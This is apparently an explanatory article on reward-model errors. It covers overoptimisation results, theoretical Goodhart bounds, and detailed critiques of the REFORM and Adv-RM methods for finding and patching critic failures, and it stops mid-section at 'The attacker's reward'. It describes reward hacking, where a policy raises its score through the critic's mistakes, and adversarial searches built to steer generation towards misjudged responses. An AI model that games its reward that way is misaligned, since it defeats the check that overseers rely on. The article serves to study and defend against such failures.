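# Finding and patching errors in reward models

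## Reward models, the procedures that rely on them, and why rare errors matter

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to predict how much people would like the response or whether it is correct. Developers of language models need so many of these scores that getting them all from people would be slow and expensive. Instead, they collect a limited number of human judgements, train a reward model to predict them, and use its scores in place of further human judgement. A reward model is also called a critic, and the language model whose outputs it scores is usually called the policy.

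Some of the predictions are wrong, and these errors matter because the scores determine which response a user sees or which responses training makes more likely. Any procedure that looks for high scores will also find responses whose scores are high by mistake. Researchers have therefore tried to find the mistakes first, by running an automated search for failure examples, inputs on which the critic's score contradicts an accepted label. They then patch the critic, usually by retraining it on those inputs with correct labels. The accepted label comes from a reference judge, which may be a person, a stronger model or the known answer to a problem.

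### Training on preference pairs

The usual training data are preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a label that marks one as better (the chosen response) and the other as worse (the rejected one). The critic gives each response a score r, and a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons turns the two scores into a probability:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

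Training adjusts the critic to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the chosen response scores 2 points above the rejected one, the reward model gives the recorded label a probability of σ(2) = 1 / (1 + 0.135), or 88%, and the loss is 0.13. Equal scores give 50% and a loss of 0.69. If the rejected response scores 2 points higher, the probability drops to 12% and the loss rises to 2.13. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap is proportional to one minus this probability, so pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost no influence on it.

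The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 points to the score of every response to a prompt does not change the loss, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The loss also constrains the critic only through the responses in the training pairs. The score of a response unlike any of these is an extrapolation that training does not check.

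The labels are also noisy because people disagree. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a pair with a predicted preference of 88% should receive the opposite label 12% of the time. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used this formula to draw 300,000 labels from the scores of a large reward model, and 33.6% of them contradicted the ranking by score.

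### Three ways to use the scores

A controller is any procedure that uses a critic's scores to choose or shape outputs. The simplest is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N responses to a prompt, the critic scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This changes the distribution of responses without changing the policy. Researchers measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the new distribution of the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 5.9 nats for N = 1,000.

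Reinforcement learning changes the policy instead. The policy writes responses, the critic scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of whatever scored well, over many rounds. Developers usually add a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy moves away from its starting model π₀, so that the quantity to maximise is

average score − β × KL(π, π₀).

The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started.

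Guided decoding uses the critic earlier, while the policy is still generating text. The critic scores candidate continuations, and those scores change which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. Learned critics also guide programs that plan moves in board games or actions for robots.

### What an average hides

A reward model can give a bad response too high a score (a false positive) or a good response too low a score (a false negative). Best-of-N sampling tolerates many false negatives, because if one good response among sixteen gets too low a score, another can usually take its place. But a single false positive will be selected if it has the highest score. False negatives do more harm when they cover a whole type of good response, such as correct solutions in an unusual format, because reinforcement learning will then train the policy not to produce them.

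Suppose a reward model gives one response in 1,000 an undeserved score high enough to beat any other response. Best-of-16 sampling would select such a response on 1.6% of prompts (1 − 0.999^16), and best-of-1,000 would select one on 63%. If someone tested the reward model beforehand on 512 responses from the same policy, there would be a 60% chance (0.999^512) that none of them would be mis-scored this way. A 95% chance of seeing even one would require about 3,000 responses. A test on random preference pairs would barely reveal the flaw, because only one pair in 500 would contain such a response, and measured accuracy would fall by at most 0.2 percentage points.

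The same example shows how a controller that relies on a nearly perfect critic can do worse with more effort. Suppose the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the critic ranks 999 responses in 1,000 exactly by quality but gives the top score to the remaining one, which is of average quality.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Chance that the N responses include a flawed one | Average true quality of the selected response |
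|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.6% | 1.74 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 9.5% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 8,192 | 8.01 | 99.97% | 0.00 |

The benefit of extra samples grows slowly, because very good responses are rare. The risk of selecting a response that the critic overrates grows almost in proportion to N until that risk is large. Eventually the risk outweighs the benefit. With 8,192 samples, the selected response is no better than a random one, even though the critic is right about 99.9% of what the policy writes.

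A KL penalty reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose one type of flawed response scores 5 points above all other responses, which score the same. With β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the flawed type by e^5, which raises it from 0.1% of outputs to 13%. With β = 0.5, the factor is e^10, and the flawed type makes up 96% of outputs.

### Overoptimisation

A similar rise and fall to the one in the table occurs with real critics, and researchers call it overoptimisation. Reward hacking is the usual term for a policy gaining reward through the critic's errors instead of through better outputs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the measurement that most later work builds on, made with models of the GPT-3 generation. Human labels at every stage of optimisation were too expensive, so the researchers simulated the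 human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy critics, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these pairs. They then optimised against a proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

The gold score first rose with optimisation and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

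best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants that depend on the reward model, and β is not the penalty weight above. For best-of-N, the formula predicts that the score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, so the whole gain is lost at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using data up to N = 1,000 before running an experiment up to N = 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to data already collected.

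Overoptimisation was less severe with larger proxies and with more training data, although below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size scarcely beat chance. Adding a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence but left the gold score at that divergence unchanged, so the penalty acted like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

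Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in true score to errors that get worse as the policy moves away from the critic's training data. For example, a critic may learn from its training pairs that longer answers are better, and go on rewarding length far beyond the point where length helps. They don't attribute the decline to plain noise because selecting on the score would then still help. If the noise were independent of quality and both were normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score would add an average of Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)) points of quality, which is less than one but never negative.

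Gao and colleagues also calculated how much periodic retraining should help, which bears directly on patches. If one splits the optimisation into k rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh data before each, their formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gold score of βd log k. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances d add up. Their simulation also doesn't capture any gap between what labellers pick and what people want, because the gold model stands in for human labellers.

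*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fit these methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's comparisons of the outputs, though a simple quadratic in d fit about equally well.

Aouad and colleagues studied the effect of data, for which the 2022 study had given no clean formula. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They raised the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000, ran best-of-N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached. That peak grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted practically as well, so the exact shape remains open.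 Growth is very slow either way, since a 500-fold increase in data raises √(log M) from 2.5 to 3.6. According to their theory, the divergence budget for optimisation should grow with log M, because a smaller budget wastes information in the data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

That theory assumes that whoever picks the pairs for labelling knows nothing about the rewards. A search for failure examples deliberately breaks this assumption by labelling responses that the critic probably misjudges. The slow growth is therefore a reason to try targeted data, but it isn't evidence of how well targeted data work. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future research.

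### More samples, weaker discrimination

Simulated gold scores leave some doubt about whether the effect occurs with critics that people use and tasks with known answers. *Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao and colleagues, International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) had publicly available critics choose among a policy's solutions to mathematics problems. The baseline was a majority vote, which needs no critic and returns the most common final answer among the same number of sampled solutions.

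In the study, a score above 90 on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a critic can tell better responses from worse ones, did not ensure that the critic was worth using. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scores 93.1 overall and 96.7 on the reasoning part. But with Llama 3.1 8B as the policy and 32 samples per problem, choosing by this critic solved 47% of a set of competition problems, while the majority vote solved 57%. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B as the policy, the same critic about matched the vote (65% against 64%). A critic that scores each step of a solution instead of the whole reached 62% with Llama.

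Part of the gap comes from the number of comparisons. If a critic ranks a correct solution above a wrong one 96.7% of the time, then under the simplifying assumption that comparisons are independent, a correct solution outscores 20 wrong ones only about half the time. The other part depends on which wrong solutions win. Li and colleagues found that as the number of samples rose, the selected answer switched from correct to incorrect in more cases, and that this happened more often with critics than with voting. Accuracy levelled off at about 30 samples, while the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the samples kept rising, so the critic was failing to select correct solutions that were available.

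Li and colleagues then looked at the highest-scoring wrong solution for each problem. Its final answer was usually a rare one, appearing fewer than five times among the samples. They attribute this to the critic's training pairs, which cover only a narrow part of what a policy can write, so a larger sample includes more responses unlike those the critic was trained on. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the policy's output more random, also produced more rare wrong answers and lowered accuracy. Purely random errors by the critic would produce some of this pattern too, because a hard problem draws many different wrong answers that each occur once or twice. But random errors alone do not explain why a critic does worse than a vote, and the explanation based on unfamiliar responses fits what Gao and colleagues inferred from their curves.

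The paper's remedy keeps the same critic but groups solutions by final answer and adds up the scores within each group, so a rare answer needs a far higher score to win. It also stops early on easy problems and reuses the openings of good solutions. Llama's accuracy rose to 67% with the step-scoring critic but was 49% with the Skywork critic, still below the plain vote. Adding up scores requires final answers that a program can match, so it does not work for essays or advice.

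### When a KL penalty cannot help

The standard defence against this is a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting model, where it should mostly write responses that the critic can judge. Whether this works depends on how extreme the critic's errors can be. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the critic's reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error, and ask what happens to V as one optimises U. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

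The answer depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how fast the probability of an error above t shrinks as t grows. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, it shrinks at least exponentially. In a heavy-tailed one it shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so very large errors are rare but more likely than in a light-tailed distribution. Kwa and colleagues prove in their first theorem that if the reward under the starting policy is heavy-tailed, then for any target, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

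The construction behind the theorem shifts a probability of c/t onto responses with rewards above t. This raises the average reward by roughly c or more. The KL divergence from the starting policy is about (c/t) × log(1/p), where p is the probability that the starting policy earns more than t. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so increasing t drives the KL divergence towards zero without reducing the gain. For example, if the chance of a reward exceeding t is t^(−3), shifting 1% of the probability onto rewards above 1,000 raises the average reward by more than 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. If the chance is e^(−t) instead, achieving a similar gain the same way requires about 9.9 nats.

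Kwa and colleagues also prove that a light-tailed quantity can change only slightly when the policy's KL divergence from the starting model is tiny. So if V is light-tailed and the heavy tail comes from the error, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while their true value stays almost the same as the starting model's. The result applies to a language model if it generates text one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text, as is normally the case in such training. The proof does not require the error to be independent of the true value.

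This result does not show that training will find these policies. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence will both grow, which could still leave room for real improvement. They also prove that loosening the penalty enough makes the optimal policy's true value arbitrarily large, provided that error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, true value has no upper limit, and the reward has a continuous distribution.

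That result depends heavily on independence, as an example from the paper shows. Let the quality V be normal with standard deviation 1, and let the error be normal with standard deviation 2 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet the average of V tends to zero as total reward grows, because very high totals come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors.

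Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and most of their tests pointed to light tails. They scored tens of thousands of sequences, some made of random tokens and some written by a chat model. They then searched for high-reward strings with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, an optimiser that repeatedly replaces some of a string's tokens. The best string scored about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, but the chat model would write it with a probability of about e^(−1340). Using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02 points. A KL penalty therefore guards well against such a string, but poorly against an overrated response that the policy writes once in a thousand attempts. The search was far from exhaustive, and light tails do not explain Gao's decline in true score. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality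 were not independent in Gao's experiments.

### Low error and high regret

Another theoretical result does not depend on extreme scores. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a critic can have low average error on its data distribution while the policy optimised against it has high regret, meaning that the policy gets much less true reward than the best available one. This can happen because the optimised policy may concentrate on responses that the data hardly contain, where errors have little effect on the average.

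An example with two responses shows how a small average error can lead to large regret. Response A is worth 1 and response B is worth 0. The critic scores A correctly but gives B a 2. If B makes up a fraction q of the data, the average error is 2q, or 0.002 when q = 0.001. A policy that maximises the critic's score always produces B, so its regret is 1, the largest possible, whatever q is.

For a given data distribution, a low enough average error guarantees that the critic ranks A above B. To rank B higher, the critic must get the difference between them wrong by at least 1. If B is the rarer response and has frequency q, this makes the average error at least q, so any critic with a lower error ranks the two correctly. But for any fixed level of error, there is a data distribution in which B is rare enough that the guarantee no longer holds. A test on ordinary data can therefore certify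 a critic for optimisation only if its average error is small compared with the frequency of the rarest response the controller could choose. For a policy that can write an astronomical number of different responses, no feasible test set comes near meeting this condition unless someone looks for B and adds it to the data.

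## Using a reward model to steer text generation towards its own errors

A reward model's own scores can guide a search for the rare responses that it misjudges. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, a procedure in which a language model writes responses one token at a time while the reward model's scores steer each choice towards an error. REFORM then adds the resulting failures, with corrected labels, to the reward model's training data and trains the reward model again. It needs no list of suspected weaknesses and no stronger model to write the examples. A later version, *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026), appeared at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

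### Guided decoding and half-written responses

REFORM turns an existing technique against the critic. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, proposed reward-guided decoding as a cheaper substitute for reinforcement learning. At each step, the language model lists its k likeliest next tokens. The critic scores the text so far with each candidate appended, and the decoder picks the token v with the highest value of

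LM(v) + w × r(text so far + v),

where LM(v) is the language model's own score for the token and w is the weight of the critic. With w = 0, this is ordinary greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token.

Khanov and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless dataset of human preferences, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, ten candidates per step and w = 1.5. The average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding. Since the same critic guided the search and measured the result, this gain shows only that the search reaches high scores. In a separate check on 300 prompts, GPT-4 rated the guided response better than or equal to the greedy one 64% of the time. With smaller models and another dataset, guided decoding reached about the same average reward as training the model with reinforcement learning against the same critic (5.98 against 5.88).

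A known weakness of guided decoding is that the critic learned from complete responses, but the decoder uses it to score fragments. A refusal may open with the same polite phrase as many compliant answers, so a fragment's score can be a poor guide to the score of the finished text. In the ARGS experiments, the critic's average score for the finished text rose with its weight, w, up to a point and then fell. In the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, the critic's own score did not fall. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a heavy weight on the critic favours short-term reward.

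Other researchers have changed the scorer. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a separate model to predict the final reward from partial text. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* presents a critic that scores all possible next tokens in one call, and a theoretical argument that earlier guided methods prefer worse sequences.

REFORM keeps the simpler approach of scoring fragments with an ordinary critic. Misleading fragment scores matter less in a search for errors, because the researchers score each finished response again and are meant to keep only those that the critic ranks wrongly. A misleading score may waste an attempt, but it can't make a correctly ranked response count as a failure.

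### Searching for both kinds of error

The search starts from a preference pair in the training data, with a chosen response y₊ and a rejected response y₋. It looks for two types of failure example: false negatives, which are new responses clearly of the preferred kind that the critic scores below y₋, and false positives, which are new responses clearly of the non-preferred kind that the critic scores above y₊.

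Pathmanathan and Huang label each response as preferred or dispreferred according to how the policy that wrote it was trained. To find false negatives, they use a policy aligned with the preference data, which should therefore write preferred responses. At each step this policy proposes its five most likely tokens, and the search favours those that lower the reward model's score. To find false positives, they train another policy on the same data with the labels in every pair swapped, and favour tokens that raise the score. No person or stronger model checks individual responses before they enter the patch. The researchers also allow an untrained policy steered by the reward model to replace the trained one, but the label would then depend on the reward model being tested.

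A search that only lowered the score would soon produce nonsense, so the method also takes into account the probability π that the policy gives each token. For false negatives, the sensible rule is to pick the token with the lowest value of

r − α log π,

where r is the critic's score with the token appended and α sets the weight of the policy's probabilities. Because log π is very negative for an unlikely token, subtracting it adds a penalty. The 2025 paper, however, prints the rule as r + α log π, which rewards unlikely tokens.

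Suppose the policy is refusing a dangerous request and has written "It's". The table shows three candidates for the next token with invented scores and probabilities, using α = 0.5 and natural logarithms.

| Next token | r | π | r − 0.5 log π | r + 0.5 log π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| illegal | 1.2 | 0.50 | 1.55 | 0.85 |
| dangerous | 0.4 | 0.30 | **1.00** | −0.20 |
| DANGEROUS | −0.5 | 0.01 | 1.80 | **−2.80** |

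With the minus sign, the search picks "dangerous", a likely word that lowers the score somewhat, but with the plus sign it picks "DANGEROUS", which the policy would write 1% of the time. The plus sign is probably a misprint, since Pathmanathan and Huang print a minus sign in the workshop version, *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*.

The code in the appendix to the 2025 paper also favours likely tokens, but only weakly. It negates the critic's scores for the five candidates and converts them to probabilities with a softmax, a function that exponentiates numbers and rescales the results to sum to one. It then adds a term for the policy's probabilities, applies the softmax again and draws a token at random from the result. The policy's probabilities also pass through a softmax before the addition, which flattens them. If every softmax uses the code's default temperature of 0.6, the search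 would choose "DANGEROUS" 53% of the time in the example, and each of the other two words 24%.

Suppose the policy gives one token a probability of 96% and four others 1% each, and the critic scores all five the same. The printed code would then choose the likely token only 34% of the time. In the middle of a word, the next token is often about this predictable, which may explain why so many of the paper's examples contain broken words.

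### Comparison with prompting

Pathmanathan and Huang compared their search with two ways of prompting a language model to alter responses. In the first, they asked the model to perturb a text at random. In the second, which follows a method by Jiang and colleagues (2025), they gave the model two responses, the critic's scores for them and a named attribute that might explain the difference, and told it to change one response along that attribute.

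The researchers tried each method once per test example and measured how often the altered response reversed the critic's ranking, how readable it was, and whether it was still of the intended kind. They scored readability as (400 − p)/400, where p is the text's perplexity under GPT-2, a measure of how poorly this older language model predicts the text. To check whether the response was still of the intended kind, they had Google's Gemini rate its harmfulness from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request) and compared the rating with that of the original response.

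Prompting found errors on non-preferred responses but mostly failed on preferred ones. The guided search did better than prompting on preferred responses and about as well on non-preferred ones, where it still missed some cases. Raising the number of candidate tokens from five to ten or more found more errors on non-preferred responses but made the texts less readable, so the researchers stayed with five.

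The comparison is somewhat unfair to Jiang's method, which aims to explain the reward model's preferences. Its prompts therefore tell the language model to make a response actually better or worse than the other response in the pair. A response that has become worse deserves a lower score, so the method's weak results on preferred responses partly reflect a different task. The workshop version gives better support for tailoring the search to the reward model. It adds a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 14B, and Pathmanathan and Huang noticed that the search against it exploited a multilingual weakness they did not see in reward models built on Mistral 7B. A fixed list of attributes could easily have omitted this weakness, though they report it only as an observation and don't say how often it occurred.

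### Whether a garbled refusal is a preferred response

The usefulness of the failure examples depends on their labels, and some of the labels in the examples that Pathmanathan and Huang print are debatable. One prompt asks how to attack a financial institution's computers and profit from the panic. Both responses in the original pair give advice on how to do it, and the critic scores the chosen one 3.3 and the rejected one 2.1. The search produced a refusal that warns against a "CybeaR AttaCK" and is full of other misspellings and stray capitals, which the critic scores −1.2. On safety grounds, that low score is an error, because a badly written refusal is better than advice on committing a crime.

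Another prompt is a request for something to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The chosen response suggests glitter or confetti and scores 3.2. The rejected one suggests dirt or cat litter, along with crushed vitamins that could cause an allergic reaction, and scores 0.7. The search produced a rambling refusal with invented words such as "rabbbiath", which scores −3.6. REFORM treats this refusal as a preferred response, so the low score counts as a false negative. But a person looking for a harmless prank could reasonably like the refusal least of the three, in which case the low score would be correct.

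The difficulty comes from treating chosen responses as good, when a preference label records only that one response was preferred to another. In the cyberattack pair, the chosen response gives criminal advice, just as the rejected one does. A policy trained on the chosen responses may usually write acceptable answers, but the guided search deliberately steers it away from its usual outputs. The further the search goes, the less we can infer about the quality of the result from the policy's training.

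Gemini's ratings are not enough to answer this question, because they measure only harmfulness, and an unreadable or useless refusal can still get the best rating. Taken literally, the comparison with the original response would even count against the cyberattack refusal, because that refusal replaces a harmful response.

The false positives are easier to accept as errors. One prompt asks for an efficient way to steal and share someone's personal data. Both original responses comply, with scores of 3.4 and 2.8. The search produced another compliant response, full of misspellings, which scores 6.0. It is no safer than the others and worse written, so its much higher score is hard to defend.

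### The patch and its puzzling size

To build the patch, Pathmanathan and Huang start from the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, the ones the critic already ranks correctly by the widest margins. They call these the most influential pairs, citing their earlier work on data poisoning (the deliberate corruption of training data). Such pairs have almost no influence on further training, though.

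The choice makes more sense once a failing variant replaces one of the two responses. If the critic scores the better response in the original pair 5 points higher, the loss is 0.007. If the variant makes the critic prefer the wrong response by 1 point, the loss rises to 1.31, so training on the new pair has a strong effect on the critic. The test is also demanding because a variant must shift the score by more than 5 points to count as a failure.

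For each selected pair, the search generates one variant of each kind. A filter then discards variants that do not reverse the critic's ranking. The remaining false negatives become new pairs in which the variant is chosen over y₋, and the remaining false positives become pairs in which y₊ is chosen over the variant. Garbled text can therefore be the chosen or the rejected response, which should discourage the critic from learning to reward or penalize garbling itself. The researchers add the new pairs to the original data and train a new critic, starting again from the open language model Mistral 7B.

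It is unclear from the reported training set sizes whether the filter removed anything. The Helpful–Harmless set grows from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs. The other dataset, PKU BeaverTails, which also contains human preferences about safety, grows from 73,907 to 81,297. Both increases are 10%, although the figure given in the paper's text is 5%. Adding two variants for every selected pair would also give 10%, which would mean the filter removed nothing. Yet the researchers say that the search missed some errors on non-preferred responses.

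The researchers may have repeated failed attempts or moved on to other pairs until they had enough variants. A simpler explanation is that the table lists planned sizes. Both totals equal 1.1 times the original size, rounded down, and 4,253 is odd, so it can't be two variants for every pair. Either way, the table doesn't show how many attempts succeeded. If unfiltered variants entered the training set, the critic would already have ranked some of them correctly, which would weaken the patch.

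Pathmanathan and Huang also compare REFORM with RRM, a method by Liu and colleagues (2025) that creates additional training pairs from within the existing dataset. RRM's training sets are eight times the original size, or 340,296 pairs for the Helpful–Harmless data. REFORM uses about a seventh as many, and Pathmanathan and Huang report that its critic was more robust to unfamiliar responses. REFORM's training set is smaller, but generating the data still takes a lot of computation. With five candidates per step and up to 512 tokens per response, writing 4,253 variants can take nearly 11 million evaluations by the critic, in addition to the computation needed to train any policies used in the search.

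### Accuracy on ordinary pairs

After retraining, accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell slightly, from 63.28% to 62.69% on the Helpful–Harmless data and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs from each dataset, these drops amount to about three and nine pairs, too few to tell whether retraining reduced accuracy slightly or not at all. The original critic's modest accuracy matters more, because its preferences already differ from the human label on roughly a third of ordinary pairs, and the patch doesn't address those errors.

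Training from scratch was essential to this result. When the researchers fine-tuned the existing reward model on only the new pairs from BeaverTails, accuracy dropped to 51.51%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Adding a loss term to keep the model's internal representations near their original values raised accuracy only to 52.32%. Fine-tuning on a few thousand unusual pairs apparently overwrote what the model had learned from ordinary ones. The abstract of the ACL paper describes REFORM as fine-tuning, but the variant that preserved accuracy trains a new reward model on all the data.

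### How robust the patched critic is

To test the patch, Pathmanathan and Huang used another language model, Llama 3 70B, to alter test responses in four ways: making the responses longer, or capitalising, repeating or misspelling harmful words. They then measured the percentage drop in the critic's win rate, which is the share of pairs in which the chosen response outscores the rejected one. For example, if a critic ranks 68% of clean pairs correctly and 34% of altered ones, its win rate has dropped by 50%.

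On average, the patched critic lost less accuracy than the original, though the researchers note a slight drop on capitals. The average improvement was 35–45% according to the ACL abstract, across critics that include one based on Mistral 7B and one based on Qwen. If this is a relative reduction in the loss, a critic that previously fell from 68% to 34% would now fall to about 48%. That would be a substantial gain, but the critic would still do no better than chance on altered responses.

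The test alters the chosen response but not the rejected one, so it measures only false negatives. A critic that gave every strangely written text a high score would pass easily. Half of the search was meant to find false positives, but the test cannot detect whether the patched critic overrates bad responses in the same styles.

Three examples in the appendix to the 2025 paper suggest this concern is real. The table gives scores from the original critic and the patched one. The appendix labels the patched critic's column "Rejected Reward", apparently by mistake.

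| Alteration and topic | Response | Original critic | Patched critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer text, opinion on the burka | Chosen | 4.63 | 3.81 |
| | Rejected | 4.50 | 2.44 |
| | Chosen, altered | −15.44 | 4.53 |
| Capitals, psychological manipulation | Chosen | 1.71 | 2.09 |
| | Rejected | 1.45 | 1.92 |
| | Chosen, altered | −0.34 | 1.47 |
| Repetition, cyberattack | Chosen | 3.28 | 3.39 |
| | Rejected | 2.08 | 2.84 |
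| | Chosen, altered | −8.38 | 8.75 |

Under the original critic, padding a response lowered its score by 20 points, and repeating some words lowered the score by almost 12. The patched critic no longer gives such large penalties, but in two of the three cases it now scores the altered text above the clean text. The repetitive cyberattack response gets 8.75, more than 5 points above the same advice in normal prose. This counts as a success in the robustness test because the response comes from the chosen side of the pair, but it is a new false positive for a controller that searches for high scores. In the example with capitals, the patch reduced the penalty from 2.1 points to 0.6, but the altered response still scores below the rejected one.

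Three printed examples are too few to tell how often the patched reward model overcorrects. The researchers could have measured this by also altering the rejected responses, or by comparing each altered response with its clean version. The examples also raise doubts about the alterations themselves. Llama rewrote the prompts along with the responses, and the padded response about the burka opens as a very long version of the question, so it may no longer be a good answer.

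The tests also closely resemble the patch. Pathmanathan and Huang describe the four alterations as outside the training distribution, which is true of the original training data. But they label their own search results "capitalization of harmful words", "verbose response" and "misspellings", which match three of the four tests. The patched critic had probably trained on many texts in a similar style, so a good result on misspelled or padded responses is weak evidence of protection against unfamiliar kinds of error.

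Some of the evidence points the other way. Llama's alterations are tidier than the search output, with whole words in capitals rather than capital letters scattered inside words, so the tests aren't copies of the training examples. Repetition isn't among the labels on the printed search results, so improvement on repetition would be the best sign that the patch carries over to a new style. And if the patch had simply taught the critic to tolerate the styles it trained on, the critic should have improved on capitals too.

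The 2025 paper does not report rerunning the guided search on the patched reward model, which would show whether failures had become harder to find or had only changed in style. The researchers do not claim general robustness. They point out that a search through text can't produce every possible failure, and that the method finds examples of errors without explaining them.

### Responses chosen and trained with the patched critic

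A patched critic should also lead to better outputs when a controller uses it. Pathmanathan and Huang tried three controllers. The first was best-of-16 sampling, in which the critic picked among responses from a policy that had only had supervised training. The other two trained the policy further, one with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and the other with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which works directly on preference pairs. For DPO, they sampled two responses to each prompt and labelled the higher-scoring one as chosen.

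On BeaverTails, Gemini rated the outputs slightly less harmful with the patched critic under all three controllers. Readability stayed about the same, and diversity changed little. With PPO, the outputs varied slightly more in word sequences and slightly less in meaning. With DPO, they varied slightly less in both. So the patch did no visible damage here and may have helped.

The researchers call the harmfulness rating a measure of utility, but a policy that refused every request would get the best possible rating. A patch that labels clumsy refusals as preferred could therefore improve the rating by making the policy refuse more often. Ruling this out would require separate ratings of how well the policy answers harmless requests.

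They credit the improvement to the critic unlearning spurious correlations, meaning surface features that happened to go with good or bad labels in the training data. As evidence, they report that the patched critic gave extremely low scores to fewer of the responses that the DPO procedure had labelled as rejected. The score for a factual answer about what crack cocaine is rose from −19.6 to 6.1, and the score for sensible advice to a regulator facing bribery rose from −11.2 to 9.0. These look like false negatives that the patch fixed. But the score for instructions for robbing a gas station also rose, from −13.4 to −4.8. The sign of a score has no meaning in itself, although the researchers note with approval that this one remains negative. It would be more useful to compare it with the scores of a refusal to the same request.

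Pathmanathan and Huang address the worry that if a critic doesn't penalize garbled text, the outputs will be garbled. They argue that the policy limits what the critic can reward, directly in best-of-N and through the KL penalty in PPO, so the critic's scores for garbled text don't matter if the policy doesn't write any.

That answer holds for a policy that almost never produces such text and for light optimisation, such as best-of-16 or the PPO training here, which the researchers stopped early. The protection weakens if the policy sometimes writes a flawed response and the critic strongly prefers it. With a penalty weight of β = 1, a 5.4-point advantage, like that of the repetitive cyberattack response, would multiply the flawed response's odds relative to the clean version by about 200. The paper prints one example of best-of-16 output with the patched critic, and it already contains misspellings,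 stray capitals and a sudden digression about impostor syndrome. It may have been the best of sixteen poor responses, and the paper doesn't show the original critic's choice for the same prompt for comparison.

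## Training an attacker on the disagreement between two reward models

REFORM steers an existing policy towards errors and bases the correct label on how that policy learned to write. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had earlier proposed training a separate agent to find the errors, an idea they called "adversarial reward functions". They pointed out that a learning system can probe its reward function for flaws, while the reward function has no way to respond. If the reward function were an agent too, it could look for situations that the learning system rates highly and a person rates poorly. They compared the idea to generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce fakes and another to spot them. They also warned that the checking agent would have to be more powerful, in some sense, than the system it checks.

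The 2016 proposal took up one paragraph. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues from NVIDIA and the Georgia Institute of Technology note that the 2016 team did not implement it, and they expect that getting the labels from people would be expensive and difficult. Their own method, Adv-RM, keeps the attacker but replaces the person with a second reward model. The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and the second reward model scores very low. The researchers then retrain the target with these responses marked as rejected.

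### The attacker's reward

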